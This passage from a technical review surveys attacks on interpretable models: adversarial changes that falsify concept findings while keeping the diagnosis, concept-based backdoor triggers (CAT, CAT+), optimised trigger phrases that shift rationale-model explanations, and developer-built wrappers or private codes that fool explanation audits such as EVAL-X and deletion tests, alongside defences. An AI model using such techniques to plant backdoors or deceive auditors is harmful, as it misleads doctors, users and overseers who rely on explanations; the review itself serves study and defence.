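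Abstention would probably not have stopped the backdoor even if it had worked as claimed. The model abstains only when it finds no relevant prototypes, and a small patch in one corner changes little of a lesion photograph. The disguising attack leaves nearly all of the original evidence in place, and the red herring adds more.

Other backdoor research targets concept bottleneck models. *CAT* (2024) planted backdoors in them months before Baniecki and Biecek's paper appeared, but they had missed it. An expanded version, *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, came out in 2026.

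## Concept models that report false findings with the right diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model can grade a knee x-ray correctly and still report a bone spur that isn't there. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) caused such errors by changing the pixels of the x-ray in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. In their example, the score for spurs on the thigh bone becomes very high while the arthritis grade stays the same. They warn that a doctor who believed the score might prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

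The knee model follows the design of Koh and colleagues: it predicts ten clinical findings from the image, then uses those findings to predict the grade. The attacker needs white-box access to the model but doesn't alter it.

### Changing the concepts and keeping the label

For an image x, Sinha and colleagues look for a change δ to the pixels that will

maximise the difference between the concepts for x and the concepts for x + δ,

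provided that both images get the same label and that no pixel changes by more than a limit ε. They pursue this goal in three ways. Erasure removes a concept that the model had reported as present, by pushing its score below a threshold of 0.5. Introduction pushes the scores of absent concepts above the threshold. Confounding does both at once.

A gradient search can't easily enforce a strict condition such as "same label", so the attacks maximise αP + βD instead. P measures how strongly the model still supports the original label, D measures how far the targeted concepts have moved, and the attacker chooses the weights α and β. Each step moves every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount, as the gradient indicates. The search stops if the label changes, if the pixels reach their limit, or after 1,000 steps for erasure and 5,000 for the other two attacks.

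It may seem odd that the label can survive this, since the model computes it from the concepts. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a bird model uses four concepts: red crown, hooked beak, white belly and long tail. A photograph has the first three but not the fourth, so its concepts are (1, 1, 1, 0). For each concept, take the weight for the predicted species minus the weight for the runner-up, and suppose these differences are (2, 1, −1, 0.5). The predicted species then leads by

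2×1 + 1×1 − 1×1 + 0.5×0 = 2

Now the attacker erases the red crown and introduces a long tail, which makes the concepts (0, 1, 1, 1). The lead becomes

2×0 + 1×1 − 1×1 + 0.5×1 = 0.5

The model still predicts the same species, although a false reason has replaced the strongest one on the list. The attacker has to choose carefully which concepts to change. Erasing the hooked beak as well would reduce the lead to −0.5 and change the label, but erasing the white belly, which counted in favour of the runner-up, would raise the lead to 1.5. With 112 concepts instead of four, far more combinations of changes leave the label unchanged.

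The example also shows that correcting a concept by hand, which Koh and colleagues presented as a main benefit of the design, can lose the right answer. If a user notices that the bird has no long tail and sets that concept back to 0, the two species tie, because the false long tail was making up for the missing red crown. The original lead returns only if the user corrects both errors.

### How often the attacks worked

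Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on handwritten digits and on 500 random images from each of the bird and knee datasets that Koh and colleagues had used. They skipped images that the model had labelled wrongly or whose concepts it had mostly failed to recognise.

They compared models trained in different ways. In joint training, the part that scores concepts and the part that predicts the label learn at the same time, so errors in predicting the label also influence the concept scores. In sequential training, the concept part learns first and then stays fixed while the label part learns. Their own hybrid schedule trains only the concept part for the first half, then trains both parts together more slowly. The last row of the table adds their defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL).

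| Training | Birds: concepts erased | X-rays: findings changed | Birds: concepts introduced | Birds: overlap after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 62% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 54% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 54% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Hybrid with RCL | 23% | 1% | 23% or 7% | 0.54 |

The erasure attack targets one concept at a time, so the 66% means that an attacker trying to remove a particular concept from a bird's list succeeds about two times in three. The knee findings are graded numbers, so the researchers counted a success when a score moved by more than 2, which they believe could significantly change a diagnosis. For introduction, the percentage is the number of new concepts divided by the length of the original list, so at 33% a list of 30 concepts gains about ten false ones. The paper gives two different figures for RCL in this test at the same pixel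 limit.

Confounding changes the list as a whole the most. The overlap is the number of concepts that appear in the lists from both before and after the attack, divided by the number that appear in either list. If both lists have 30 concepts, an overlap of 0.20 means that they share only ten.

An ordinary attack, which targets only the prediction, erased 1% of the bird concepts and changed none of the x-ray findings by enough to count. The attacker evidently has to target the concepts to remove them reliably. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a less constrained concept attack on models that recognise unfamiliar classes from descriptions of their features. The attack pushes the predicted concepts as far as possible from their original values and doesn't try to preserve the label. Ignoring the label makes the search easier, but a user who notices that the label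 is wrong has a reason to doubt the concepts too.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, and suggest that it ties them to the label through accidental correlations. The erasure rates support this conclusion, but the confounding attack on x-rays doesn't, since it moved the findings by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and only 0.57 in the joint one. Sequential training also raises the error rate for species on ordinary bird photographs from 19% to 24%, though it lowers the error rate for concepts from 13% to 7%.

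It is hard to tell how visible the changes were. The paper gives the pixel limit as 0.2 for birds and 10 for x-rays without stating the scale, and these can't both refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. Doubling the limit for birds raised the erasure rate on the joint model to 99%, but the researchers concede that images begin to look altered at higher limits.

### Training on images with the wrong concepts

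RCL is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. For each training image, the program first changes the pixel values by a small step in the direction that most increases the error in the concept scores, and repeats this several times within the pixel limit. The resulting image looks like the original to a person, but the model gets many of its concepts wrong.

The program then adds up three errors:

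γ × (label error) + λ × (concept error) + α × (error on the altered image)

The first two refer to the original image, and γ, λ and α set how much each error counts. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total, then uses the updated model to produce new altered images. Over time, the model should learn to give the right concepts for both versions of an image. The hybrid schedule applies here too, so only the concept part changes in the first half of training.

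The paper's main text defines the third error as the error in the altered image's concepts, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses the error in the image's label. The difference matters because training a model only to keep its label on altered images does not directly train it to keep its findings.

On birds, RCL reduced erasure from 59% to 23% compared with the same schedule without it. But on ordinary photographs, it raised the share of wrong species from 21% to 28% and the share of wrong concepts from 11% to 18%, or from about 12 to 20 of the 112. A hospital that rarely faces attackers might reasonably decide that making the list harder to falsify isn't worth this loss of accuracy for a model of this kind. On x-rays the loss was smaller. The typical error in the grade rose from 0.40 to 0.45, and the error in the findings fell slightly.

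Sinha and colleagues tested RCL only against their own attacks, which they had not designed to defeat RCL in particular, so 23% and 1% are the rates for an attacker who hasn't adapted to the defence. They also tried larger pixel limits, and erasure on birds reached 36% at two and a half times the original limit.

Such a test matters most for the x-ray result. The confounding attack changed the findings by an average of 0.0019 with RCL, compared with 0.70 for the hybrid model without it, and the erasure rate stayed at 1% even when the limit doubled. The findings may have become that stable, or the gradients may no longer point the search in a useful direction. In the second case, an attack that searches differently could still succeed.

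### What a score can carry besides its concept

The concept list can also mislead without an attack, because graded scores can carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Two species might both have black wings. Say the model scores the concept "black wings" at 0.90 for one species and 0.98 for the other, and the label part has a weight difference of 50 for this concept. The gap of 0.08 then contributes 50 × 0.08 = 4 to the decision, twice the lead in the earlier example. The user correctly sees "black wings" for both birds, but a trait they share can't distinguish them. Something else in the photograph, perhaps the shape of the tail, raised the score from 0.90 to 0.98, and it is missing from the explanation.

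Joint training encourages this, because raising one score by 0.08 may be the easiest way to reduce the error in the label. Sequential training removes that incentive, because the concept part finishes training before the label part starts. But the scores still have decimals, and the label part can learn to use whatever information those decimals happen to contain.

The standard bird data adds another kind of leakage. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, point out that the usual version gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so a photograph that doesn't show the belly may still have a label for its colour. A model can only learn to report the colour of a hidden belly correctly by recognising the species, or something close to it, from the rest of the bird. The user then takes the belly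 as a reason for the species, when the model inferred the belly from the species. Consistent with this, Margeloiu and colleagues, whose work Sinha and colleagues cite, found that maps of the pixels influencing a concept's score did not show where that concept was in the image.

Opsahl and Antun also found that their concept models got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the bird photographs. They consider this about as good as random guessing, because most of the concepts are absent from any given bird. The joint model of Sinha and colleagues had a fairly similar error rate. It got 13% of the concepts wrong, or about 15 per photograph, and still named the right species 81% of the time. A correct species name is therefore weak evidence that the list of concepts is correct, even when nobody has attacked the model. These figures don't prove that leakage produced the right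 answers, since the other 97 concepts might have been enough.

A developer can also openly add a connection that lets information bypass the concepts. Opsahl and Antun built models in which such a connection carries other features of the image directly to the part that predicts the label. These models were generally more accurate than ordinary concept models when training data was scarce. Opsahl and Antun added the connection to improve accuracy and did not claim that the result was interpretable. A company that displayed only the concepts of such a model would leave out part of the computation. An auditor who can inspect the architecture should find the extra connection quickly, but leakage is much harder to find because the information travels through the concept scores themselves.

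### The same findings with a different label

If scores carry hidden information, an attacker should be able to change the label without changing the list of concepts. Opsahl and Antun did this with an attack that builds on a standard method, which repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the error in the label. After each step, the attack checks whether any concept is about to switch between present and absent. If one is, the attack cancels or reverses the pixel changes that push it toward switching.

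The researchers counted the attack as a success when it changed the label without changing any concept prediction. It succeeded on 57.4% of the bird test images, compared with 16.2% for the standard method without the extra check. They also made artificial pictures of two shapes, in which the model has to name the combination and the concepts are features such as colour and outline. There the attack succeeded on 35.5% of images with five concepts and 26.6% with nine, both about four points more than the standard method. They searched for the settings that worked best, so these are the attack's best results rather than typical ones.

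This is possible only because the scores have decimals, since the label depends only on the scores. Suppose 50 of the 112 scores each move by 0.1 without crossing 0.5, and each has a weight difference of 1. The displayed list stays the same, but the predicted species' lead falls by 5. This is probably one reason the attack worked so much better on birds, where it could spread the change over many more concepts.

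Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, found a related pattern in images made by a generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into pictures. They changed those numbers slightly, or switched individual concepts on or off before the generator drew the bird. Changes of label were more closely related to the total change in the model's concept scores than to the number of concepts that had changed in the picture. Counting the concepts that switch between present and absent can therefore miss much of what changes the label.

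Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the label part would stop the reverse attack, because identical lists would then always produce identical labels. But it wouldn't stop erasure or introduction. The four-concept example used only zeros and ones, and its label still didn't change.

Another defence aims to make the label less sensitive to small changes in the concept scores. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates the shortest distance the concept scores must move to change the label, and adds a training term that rewards a longer distance. The method, SPECTRA, reportedly raises this distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original model's.

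The larger distance, 4,249.58, can't describe a real attack because it requires scores that the model can't produce. The model has 312 concepts with scores between 0 and 1, so even moving every score from one extreme to the other would give a distance of √312, or about 17.7. The setting that produced 4,249.58 also reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 61.6%. The small loss of accuracy occurred at the setting Sridhar recommends, where the distance is 14.30 and accuracy is 70.2%. That would still be a large improvement, since reaching 14.30 would mean fully reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts. But the calculation changes the scores directly, and apart from a few example images, the paper doesn't test how hard it is to change the label by altering pixels. The result also reveals little about false findings with the right label, because SPECTRA protects the label but not the list of concepts.

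### Triggers made of concepts

A training attack can use the concepts themselves as a trigger. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* describes one such attack, called CAT. For birds, the attacker picks a target species and 20 of 116 concepts. In a small share of the training examples from other species, the attacker sets those 20 concepts to fixed values and changes the label to the target species, but leaves the photographs unchanged. A model trained on this data learns to predict the target species whenever the 20 concepts have those values.

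CAT chooses concepts that matter little for recognising the target species, so that the changes attract less attention. It marks them all as present if most concepts in the data are absent, and all as absent if most are present. A stronger version, CAT+, builds the trigger one concept at a time, each time adding the concept and value most closely associated with the target label.

With 5% of the training examples altered, CAT's trigger changed the prediction to the target species in 35.9% of cases, and CAT+'s trigger did so in 87.5%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.7% to 78.2% with CAT and 78.8% with CAT+. With 10% altered, CAT+'s trigger worked in 93.0% of cases, but accuracy fell to 75.5%, which a careful buyer might notice.

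The researchers achieved these success rates by editing the concept scores directly to insert the trigger. Someone who can only submit a photograph would have to change its pixels until the model produced the right 20 values. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves it for further research, though it includes a few preliminary images. The introduction attack of Sinha and colleagues suggests one way to change the pixels, but that attack could add whichever concepts were easy, whereas a trigger needs particular ones. A user with permission to correct concepts by hand could just enter the trigger.

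To test whether people would notice, the researchers gave three computer-vision experts 30 samples with the trigger and 30 without, and asked them to identify the altered ones by looking at the samples' concepts. The experts' F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. GPT-4 Vision, an older OpenAI model, scored between 0.605 and 0.652 in three runs. Calling every sample altered would have scored 0.667, only slightly below the best expert. Three people are too few for a firm estimate, and bird experts might have done better.

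Much of the same team proposed a defence called ConceptGuard in *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It groups concepts by the similarity of their names, so different descriptions of the beak, for example, tend to end up together. It then trains a separate label predictor on each group and lets the predictors vote, so a trigger confined to one group can corrupt only one vote.

ConceptGuard used four groups for birds. With 5% of the data altered and a trigger of 20 concepts, it cut the success rate of CAT+ from 89.7% to 17.2% and that of CAT from 44.7% to 11.6%. Accuracy barely fell, and when there was no attack it was slightly higher with ConceptGuard (83.0%) than without it (81.7%). Most of these experiments targeted the same species, which was easy to attack. Across 13 other species, the success rate of CAT+ ranged from 17.9% to 95.1% without a defence and from 9.5% to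 30.5% with ConceptGuard.

Lai and colleagues also prove that a prediction can't change as long as the trigger is small enough:

number of trigger concepts ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

In the worst case, each trigger concept sits in a different group and moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. Four predictors that all agree produce a lead of four votes, so the guarantee covers at most two trigger concepts. The attack used 20, so the fall from 89.7% to 17.2% was measured in experiments but isn't guaranteed. The defence also didn't always help. With a trigger of 23 concepts and 2% of the data altered, CAT's success rose from 20.4% to 23.3%. On a data set of 50 kinds of animal, dividing the concepts into five groups raised CAT+'s success from 63.8% to 67.5%, although six groups reduced it to 9.2%. An attacker who knows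 the concepts' names could probably reproduce the grouping and spread the trigger to suit it, but Lai and colleagues did not test this.

### Are concept models safer than prototype networks?

When Baniecki and Biecek recommended concept models for secure uses, they offered reasons but no experiments on such models.

Their best reason is that nobody can swap a concept model's evidence for pictures of cars, because the evidence consists of names, and labelled training images determine what the names mean. An auditor can also use labelled images to check whether the "bone spur" score is high for x-rays in which radiologists have marked bone spurs and low for the rest. There is no comparable right answer for how closely a patch of skin resembles a stored prototype. The check would expose a developer who had attached the wrong names to the scores, but it has limits, since a concept can be accurate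 on ordinary images and still leak information or be vulnerable to an input attack.

Baniecki and Biecek also expected a fixed set of concepts to leave less room for shortcuts, or at least to ensure that any shortcut is named. Leakage is a strong objection to this, because the word "portable" on a chest x-ray could raise the score for a genuine finding by a few hundredths, and the user would see only the name of the finding.

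They also thought that backdoors would be easier to discover, because a person can compare a named concept with the picture. This is partly true. A doctor can see that an x-ray has no bone spur, but a user cannot catch a backdoored PIP-Net this way, because the ordinary skin it displays really is in the photograph. The comparison helps most when there are ten findings and an expert has time to check them all. It helps less with 112 concepts, and not at all when the attack leaves the list unchanged. Opsahl and Antun changed the label of more than half of the bird photographs without changing the list, by altering only the pixels. A developer who controls the training has much more freedom, so a backdoor that changes the diagnosis but preserves the list of findings seems feasible, though neither CAT nor CAT+ attempts it.

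The evidence does not clearly show that concept models resist input attacks better than prototype models. Hoffmann and colleagues moved a prototype's match to a different patch in 93.0% to 99.5% of images, while Sinha and colleagues erased 54% to 66% of the concepts they targeted in undefended concept models. These rates are not directly comparable, because the attacks had different pixel limits and Hoffmann and colleagues needed to move the match of only one of five prototypes, to any other patch. An attacker who needed to erase only one of five concepts would also succeed more often.

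Researchers disagree about whether concepts make a model more or less robust than an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to what each experiment measured. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) measured the final label and found that concept models withstood weak and moderate attacks better, while Sinha and colleagues examined the concepts and found them fragile. Both can be right, because an attacker who wants to falsify the findings also wants the label to stay the same. In their own bird experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the concept model changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength they tried, but the difference was statistically significant only when they switched five of the 15 concepts. On a simpler data set with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable.

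## Text models whose selected words can be moved by an inserted phrase

Adding a meaningless phrase to a beer review can make a rationale model highlight the wrong words while it still rates the beer correctly. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "yet coincidentally first as given". This can happen even though the explanation is a piece of the text itself and the classifier sees nothing else, which might be expected to make such models harder to fake than concept models.

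### How the extractor learns what to select

The extractor usually has to learn which words to select using only the error in the predicted label, as in Lei and colleagues' original design. Training adjusts both parts together, so the classifier gets better at interpreting the selected words, and the extractor gets better at selecting words that the classifier can interpret.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a common later version of the objective, which sets a target length instead of penalising every selected word:

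prediction error + λ₁ × |k/n − s| + λ₂ × (number of switches)

Here k is the number of selected words, n is the length of the text and s is the share of words the developer wants selected. A switch is a point where the selection starts or stops. In a 100-word review with s = 0.1, an unbroken ten-word phrase incurs no penalty from the second term and has two switches, while ten scattered words can have 20. Neither added term requires the selected words to be relevant. Only the prediction error favors relevant words, and it does so indirectly.

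The argument for treating the selected words as the reason for a prediction is that the unselected words can't affect the classifier, a guarantee that researchers call "certification of exclusion". But the unselected words can affect the extractor, whose choice of words can signal the class to the classifier. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an extractor that selects a single comma from every text of one class and a single full stop from every text of the other, so the classifier can predict the class without seeing any informative words.

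### Searching for the phrase

Zhang and colleagues attacked models that were already trained, with white-box access to each. They call the inserted words a trigger, although nobody has planted a backdoor in the models. The trigger is 25 words long, and they insert it in five groups of five, between sentences and at the end. The same 25 words have to work on every text in a data set.

In the targeted version of the attack, the extractor should select all the inserted words and none of the original ones. The search minimises

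(distance from this target selection) + 0.9 × (change in the prediction)

The distance is the average squared difference between the two selections, where a selected word counts as 1 and any other word as 0. Suppose the extractor selects the second and third words of a six-word sentence, and the attacker inserts two words at the front. The target is then (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the extractor now selects the first inserted word and keeps its two original choices, the selection is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). It differs from the target in three of eight places, so the distance is 0.375. The untargeted version only pushes the extractor away from its original choices, regardless of which words it selects instead.

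The second term penalizes changes to the prediction but does not rule them out. Zhang and colleagues treated predictions as consistent if accuracy changed by no more than 5%, and they measured the explanations only on texts that kept their label.

Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the search uses gradients to choose which real tokens to try. It starts with a trigger made of 25 copies of an arbitrary token. For each one, the program moves the token's vector a step in the direction that lowers the objective, then finds the 15 real tokens whose vectors are closest to the new position. It tries all 15 and keeps the one that lowers the objective most. The program repeats this until the trigger stops changing, for at most 100 rounds.

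Zhang and colleagues tested five rationale models, including Lei and colleagues' original design. The data sets contained reviews of films, beers and hotels, claims to check against a document, and reading-comprehension questions. The researchers used two encoders, BERT and a smaller recurrent network called a GRU, and trained each model both with and without human labels showing which words were relevant. With two versions of the attack, this made 200 tests.

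All five models were vulnerable. The table shows the results for one of them, SPECTRA, on beer reviews. For comparison, it includes hand-written sentences from *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) that were designed to change the prediction. Overlap is an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match.

| | Optimised trigger | Hand-written sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.67% → 91.13% | 91.07% → 76.92% |
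| Overlap with human-marked words | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Share of inserted words selected | 51.13% | 14.91% |
| Overlap between old and new selections | 58.48 | 83.29 |
| The same, within human-marked passages | 83.08 | 90.74 |

The last row suggests why the verdict survived the optimised trigger. Within the passages that people had marked, SPECTRA mostly kept its earlier choices, so the classifier still received most of the useful words, along with many irrelevant ones. The attack made the explanation worse but did not replace it with a convincing false one. Zhang and colleagues say their aim was to make users distrust the models. An attacker who wanted to deceive users could try to make the model select plausible-looking words, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. A reader would also probably notice 25 strange words in a review.

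In other models, the selected words shifted to less relevant text. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Lei and colleagues' design on beer reviews, the selection shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected samples. With another model, the selection shifted in 48.1% of the affected samples to text unrelated to the beer's appearance, which the model had to judge.

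Neither a stronger encoder nor training on human-marked words protected the explanation from the attack. BERT's selections matched the human-marked words better than the GRU's before the attack. The attack generally reduced BERT's overlap by more, but by a smaller proportion. Models trained on human-marked words still selected trigger words and dropped some of the marked words they had chosen before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both improvements giving the attacker more accurate gradients. They also tried adversarial training aimed at the prediction, which did not significantly protect the explanation and in one case made the damage worse. Triggers found on one model worked only slightly less well on others, so an attacker may not need the parameters of the model under attack.

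Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers test rationale models with attacks on both the prediction and the explanation, and develop defences against meaningless selections. They also call for shared benchmarks with better measures, because overlap with human-marked words can stay the same even when the model selects different words.

### Can the extractor screen out a misleading sentence?

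An extractor might protect the prediction by leaving out text an attacker has added. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" into favourable beer reviews. The accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, while SPECTRA's fell from 95.4% to 89.7%. Rationale models lost less accuracy than ordinary classifiers on four of the five tasks.

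On hotel reviews the result was the opposite. The ordinary classifier fell from 99.5% to 79.3%, and SPECTRA fell from 94.5% to 51.3%, about as good as guessing. When the researchers inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the extractor of another rationale model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, presumably because it had learned to select such words in reviews about cleanliness. Once the extractor selects a misleading word, the classifier receives little other text that could offset it.

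Training on human-marked words again made the models more vulnerable. On claim checking, it increased the accuracy lost under attack from 5.2 to 8.8 points. On reading questions, the model selected the attack sentence 58.7% of the time with this training and 35.8% without it. A different training method added two random Wikipedia sentences to each text and penalised the extractor for selecting them. This raised accuracy under attack on claim checking from 82.6% to 87.0%, even though the attack sentences were not from Wikipedia.

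These attacks were fairly crude. Chen and colleagues deliberately used sentences that did not depend on any model's parameters, and they thought strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models.

### A private code

Because the extractor can select any words, a developer can fake the explanation without changing the input. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple method. The developer trains a black-box classifier on whole texts, then builds an extractor that runs this classifier and selects the first word if the prediction is positive or the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns to predict the sentiment from the selected words, which only requires counting them. The resulting model is as accurate as the black box, but it displays "The" as the reason for classifying the review "The acting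 is superb" as positive.

Nobody would believe that explanation, so Zheng and colleagues make the extractor select the three most positive words if the black box's verdict is positive, and the three most negative if it is negative. The user sees "superb" even if the black box based its verdict on the director's name. The developer can then train one network to imitate both the black box and the selection rule, so that an auditor would find no separate black box. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding the extractor is no different from accepting a black box's prediction.

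A private code between the extractor and the classifier can develop in ordinary training, whereas a developer has to add an attention penalty on purpose. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an extractor-classifier method, on handwritten digits and allowed the extractor to pass only one pixel of each image to the classifier. The classifier still named 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel contains almost no information about a digit's shape, but each image has 784 pixel positions and there are only ten digits. The extractor can therefore identify the digit itself and signal its answer through the position of the pixel it selects.

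In text, punctuation can serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues show a model that correctly judged a beer's appearance as positive after selecting only a full stop. They chose this example because it is striking, so it doesn't show how common such codes are. Another of their experiments suggests how such a code might start. They trained an extractor to select about 10% of each review with no reward for accuracy, which made its choices effectively random. A classifier trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same selections, so the selected text can't have contained much real evidence.

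The first classifier did not do well on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns. In normal training, however, the extractor also adapts to the classifier. If the classifier happens to associate full stops with praise, the extractor can reduce the error by selecting full stops from favourable reviews and avoiding them in the rest, so that a selected full stop does come to indicate a favourable review.

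The extractor can also use a feature to select what to show without showing the feature itself. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is the relevant evidence when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest x-ray is more useful when it is normal. The extractor can use the troponin level to pass on only the right scan, and the classifier can recover the level from which scan it receives, so the doctor would not learn that troponin mattered. In artificial data with a similar switch, jointly trained models showed the switching feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it was relevant in all of them.

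It is hard to learn from examples how an extractor selects words, even if its selections contain no hidden code. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected words changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the first model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, about as many as expected from guessing.

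### Testing the words without the code

A new classifier trained on a model's selections would learn a private code too, so it would not expose the code. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, instead trains an evaluator on randomly chosen pieces of the input. A coin flip determines whether the evaluator sees each feature of each training example. The choice of features therefore contains no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn to predict the label only from the values of the visible features.

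The auditor then gives the evaluator the model's explanations. If they contain real evidence, the evaluator should predict the label about as well as the model's own classifier. But if the explanation is a full stop, the evaluator can only guess, because it was trained on full stops kept at random from both kinds of review. On the one-pixel digits, accuracy dropped from 96.0% with L2X's own classifier to 11.4% with the evaluator, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest x-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, three jointly trained methods had at least 73% accuracy with their own classifiers but only 52% to 54% with EVAL-X.

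EVAL-X is much worse at detecting a code made of sensible words. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a classifier's verdict on a film review and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data, using no other information about how the classifier had reached it. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. They counted an explanation as a code only if this gap exceeded ten points, so the ten-word code passed. With 100 words, the gap nearly disappeared. With five words, the evaluator's accuracy was 77.6%, so the test would have caught the code.

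Zheng and colleagues' disguise selects words in much the same way and would probably pass too. EVAL-X tests whether the displayed words support the label, which they can do even if the model based its prediction on something else. An attacker who knows the evaluator's parameters needs only one word, because the extractor can search the text for any word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer.

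Hsia and colleagues also defeated tests that delete the highlighted words and measure how much the model's confidence drops. They built a wrapper around a classifier that detects whether its input is a full review, only the highlighted words or only the other words. For full reviews, it normally passes on the original prediction and explanation. When the highlighted words are missing, it assigns almost no confidence to the original label. On film reviews, this raised the measured drop for attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly highlighted words, the drop rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which was higher than for any genuine method without the wrapper. A developer who knows that an auditor will delete words could use the same trick.

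### Training against codes

One way to prevent a private code is to stop the classifier from learning it. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X trains the classifier on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and trains the extractor to find pieces that this classifier can use. On digits, REAL-X had 93.8% accuracy with its own classifier and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 chest x-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

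In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a second classifier on full texts, freeze it, and use it to check that the selected words still point to the right label. One of their ordinary models selected a lone dash as its reason for a negative verdict, but a dash would give the frozen classifier no evidence for that label. The method improved overlap with human-marked words by up to 8.6% over the best earlier method.

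Chang and colleagues train two extractors to compete. The first selects evidence of praise from favourable reviews, the second is trained to find equally convincing evidence in unfavourable ones, and a third network is trained to tell their selections apart. Selecting a full stop doesn't help the first extractor, because the second can easily select one too. The first does better by selecting words that are much more common in favourable reviews. Chang and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal in a simplified setting where words occur independently.

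*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* uses an attacker during training. For each review, the attacker selects words that make the classifier give the wrong verdict, such as a full stop from a negative review if the classifier has learned to associate full stops with praise. The classifier is then trained to assign equal probability to both verdicts when given the attacker's selections. Liu and colleagues report that this increased the overlap between the model's selected words and those marked by humans in all nine of their main beer-review comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

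Overlap between a model's selected words and those marked by humans measures plausibility, and a disguised code can score well on it. Designs that prevent meaningless selections on ordinary text may also fail under attack. FR, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, discourages such selections by sharing an encoder between the extractor and the classifier. On hotel reviews, the attack still shifted FR's selections towards meaningless tokens in 66.6% of affected samples.

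In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) avoid the problem by using a single model that classifies the full text and, in the same pass, scores how much each word supports each class. To train the scores, they blank out words and check how the model's own prediction changes, but they never train the classifier on the selected words. The selection can't become a code for the classifier to read, because the prediction doesn't depend on it. This also removes the guarantee that the classifier saw only the displayed words, and makes the explanation closer to a post-hoc one.

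## Graph classifiers trained to display a planted explanation

A developer can train a graph classifier to display chosen atoms of a molecule as its reasons while classifying molecules almost as well as before. Azzolin and colleagues did this with GSAT, a model that predicts whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. Its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6%, and its explanations closely matched the planted ones. The researchers also proved that in several graph models, a private code like those in text models can be optimal under the training objective.

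### Counting red and blue nodes

A graph neural network gives each node of a graph a vector, repeatedly mixes each node's vector with those of the nodes directly connected to it, and predicts a label from the combined result.

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT, which adds to a graph classifier an extractor that gives each edge a probability (or each node, in the version that Azzolin and colleagues used). During training, GSAT keeps each edge with that probability, and the classifier predicts from what is left. A penalty pulls every probability towards a baseline r, such as 0.7, so training favours raising a probability to 1 only where losing the edge would hurt accuracy. The user sees the parts with probabilities close to 1. Miao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these parts contain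 no patterns that merely happen to correlate with the label.

Azzolin and colleagues invented a simple task, called RBGV, to show what can still go wrong. Each graph has a varying number of red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green and one violet node. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones and negative otherwise. The following model gets every graph right:

- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if there are not.
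- The classifier answers "positive" if it receives the violet node and "negative" if it receives the green one.

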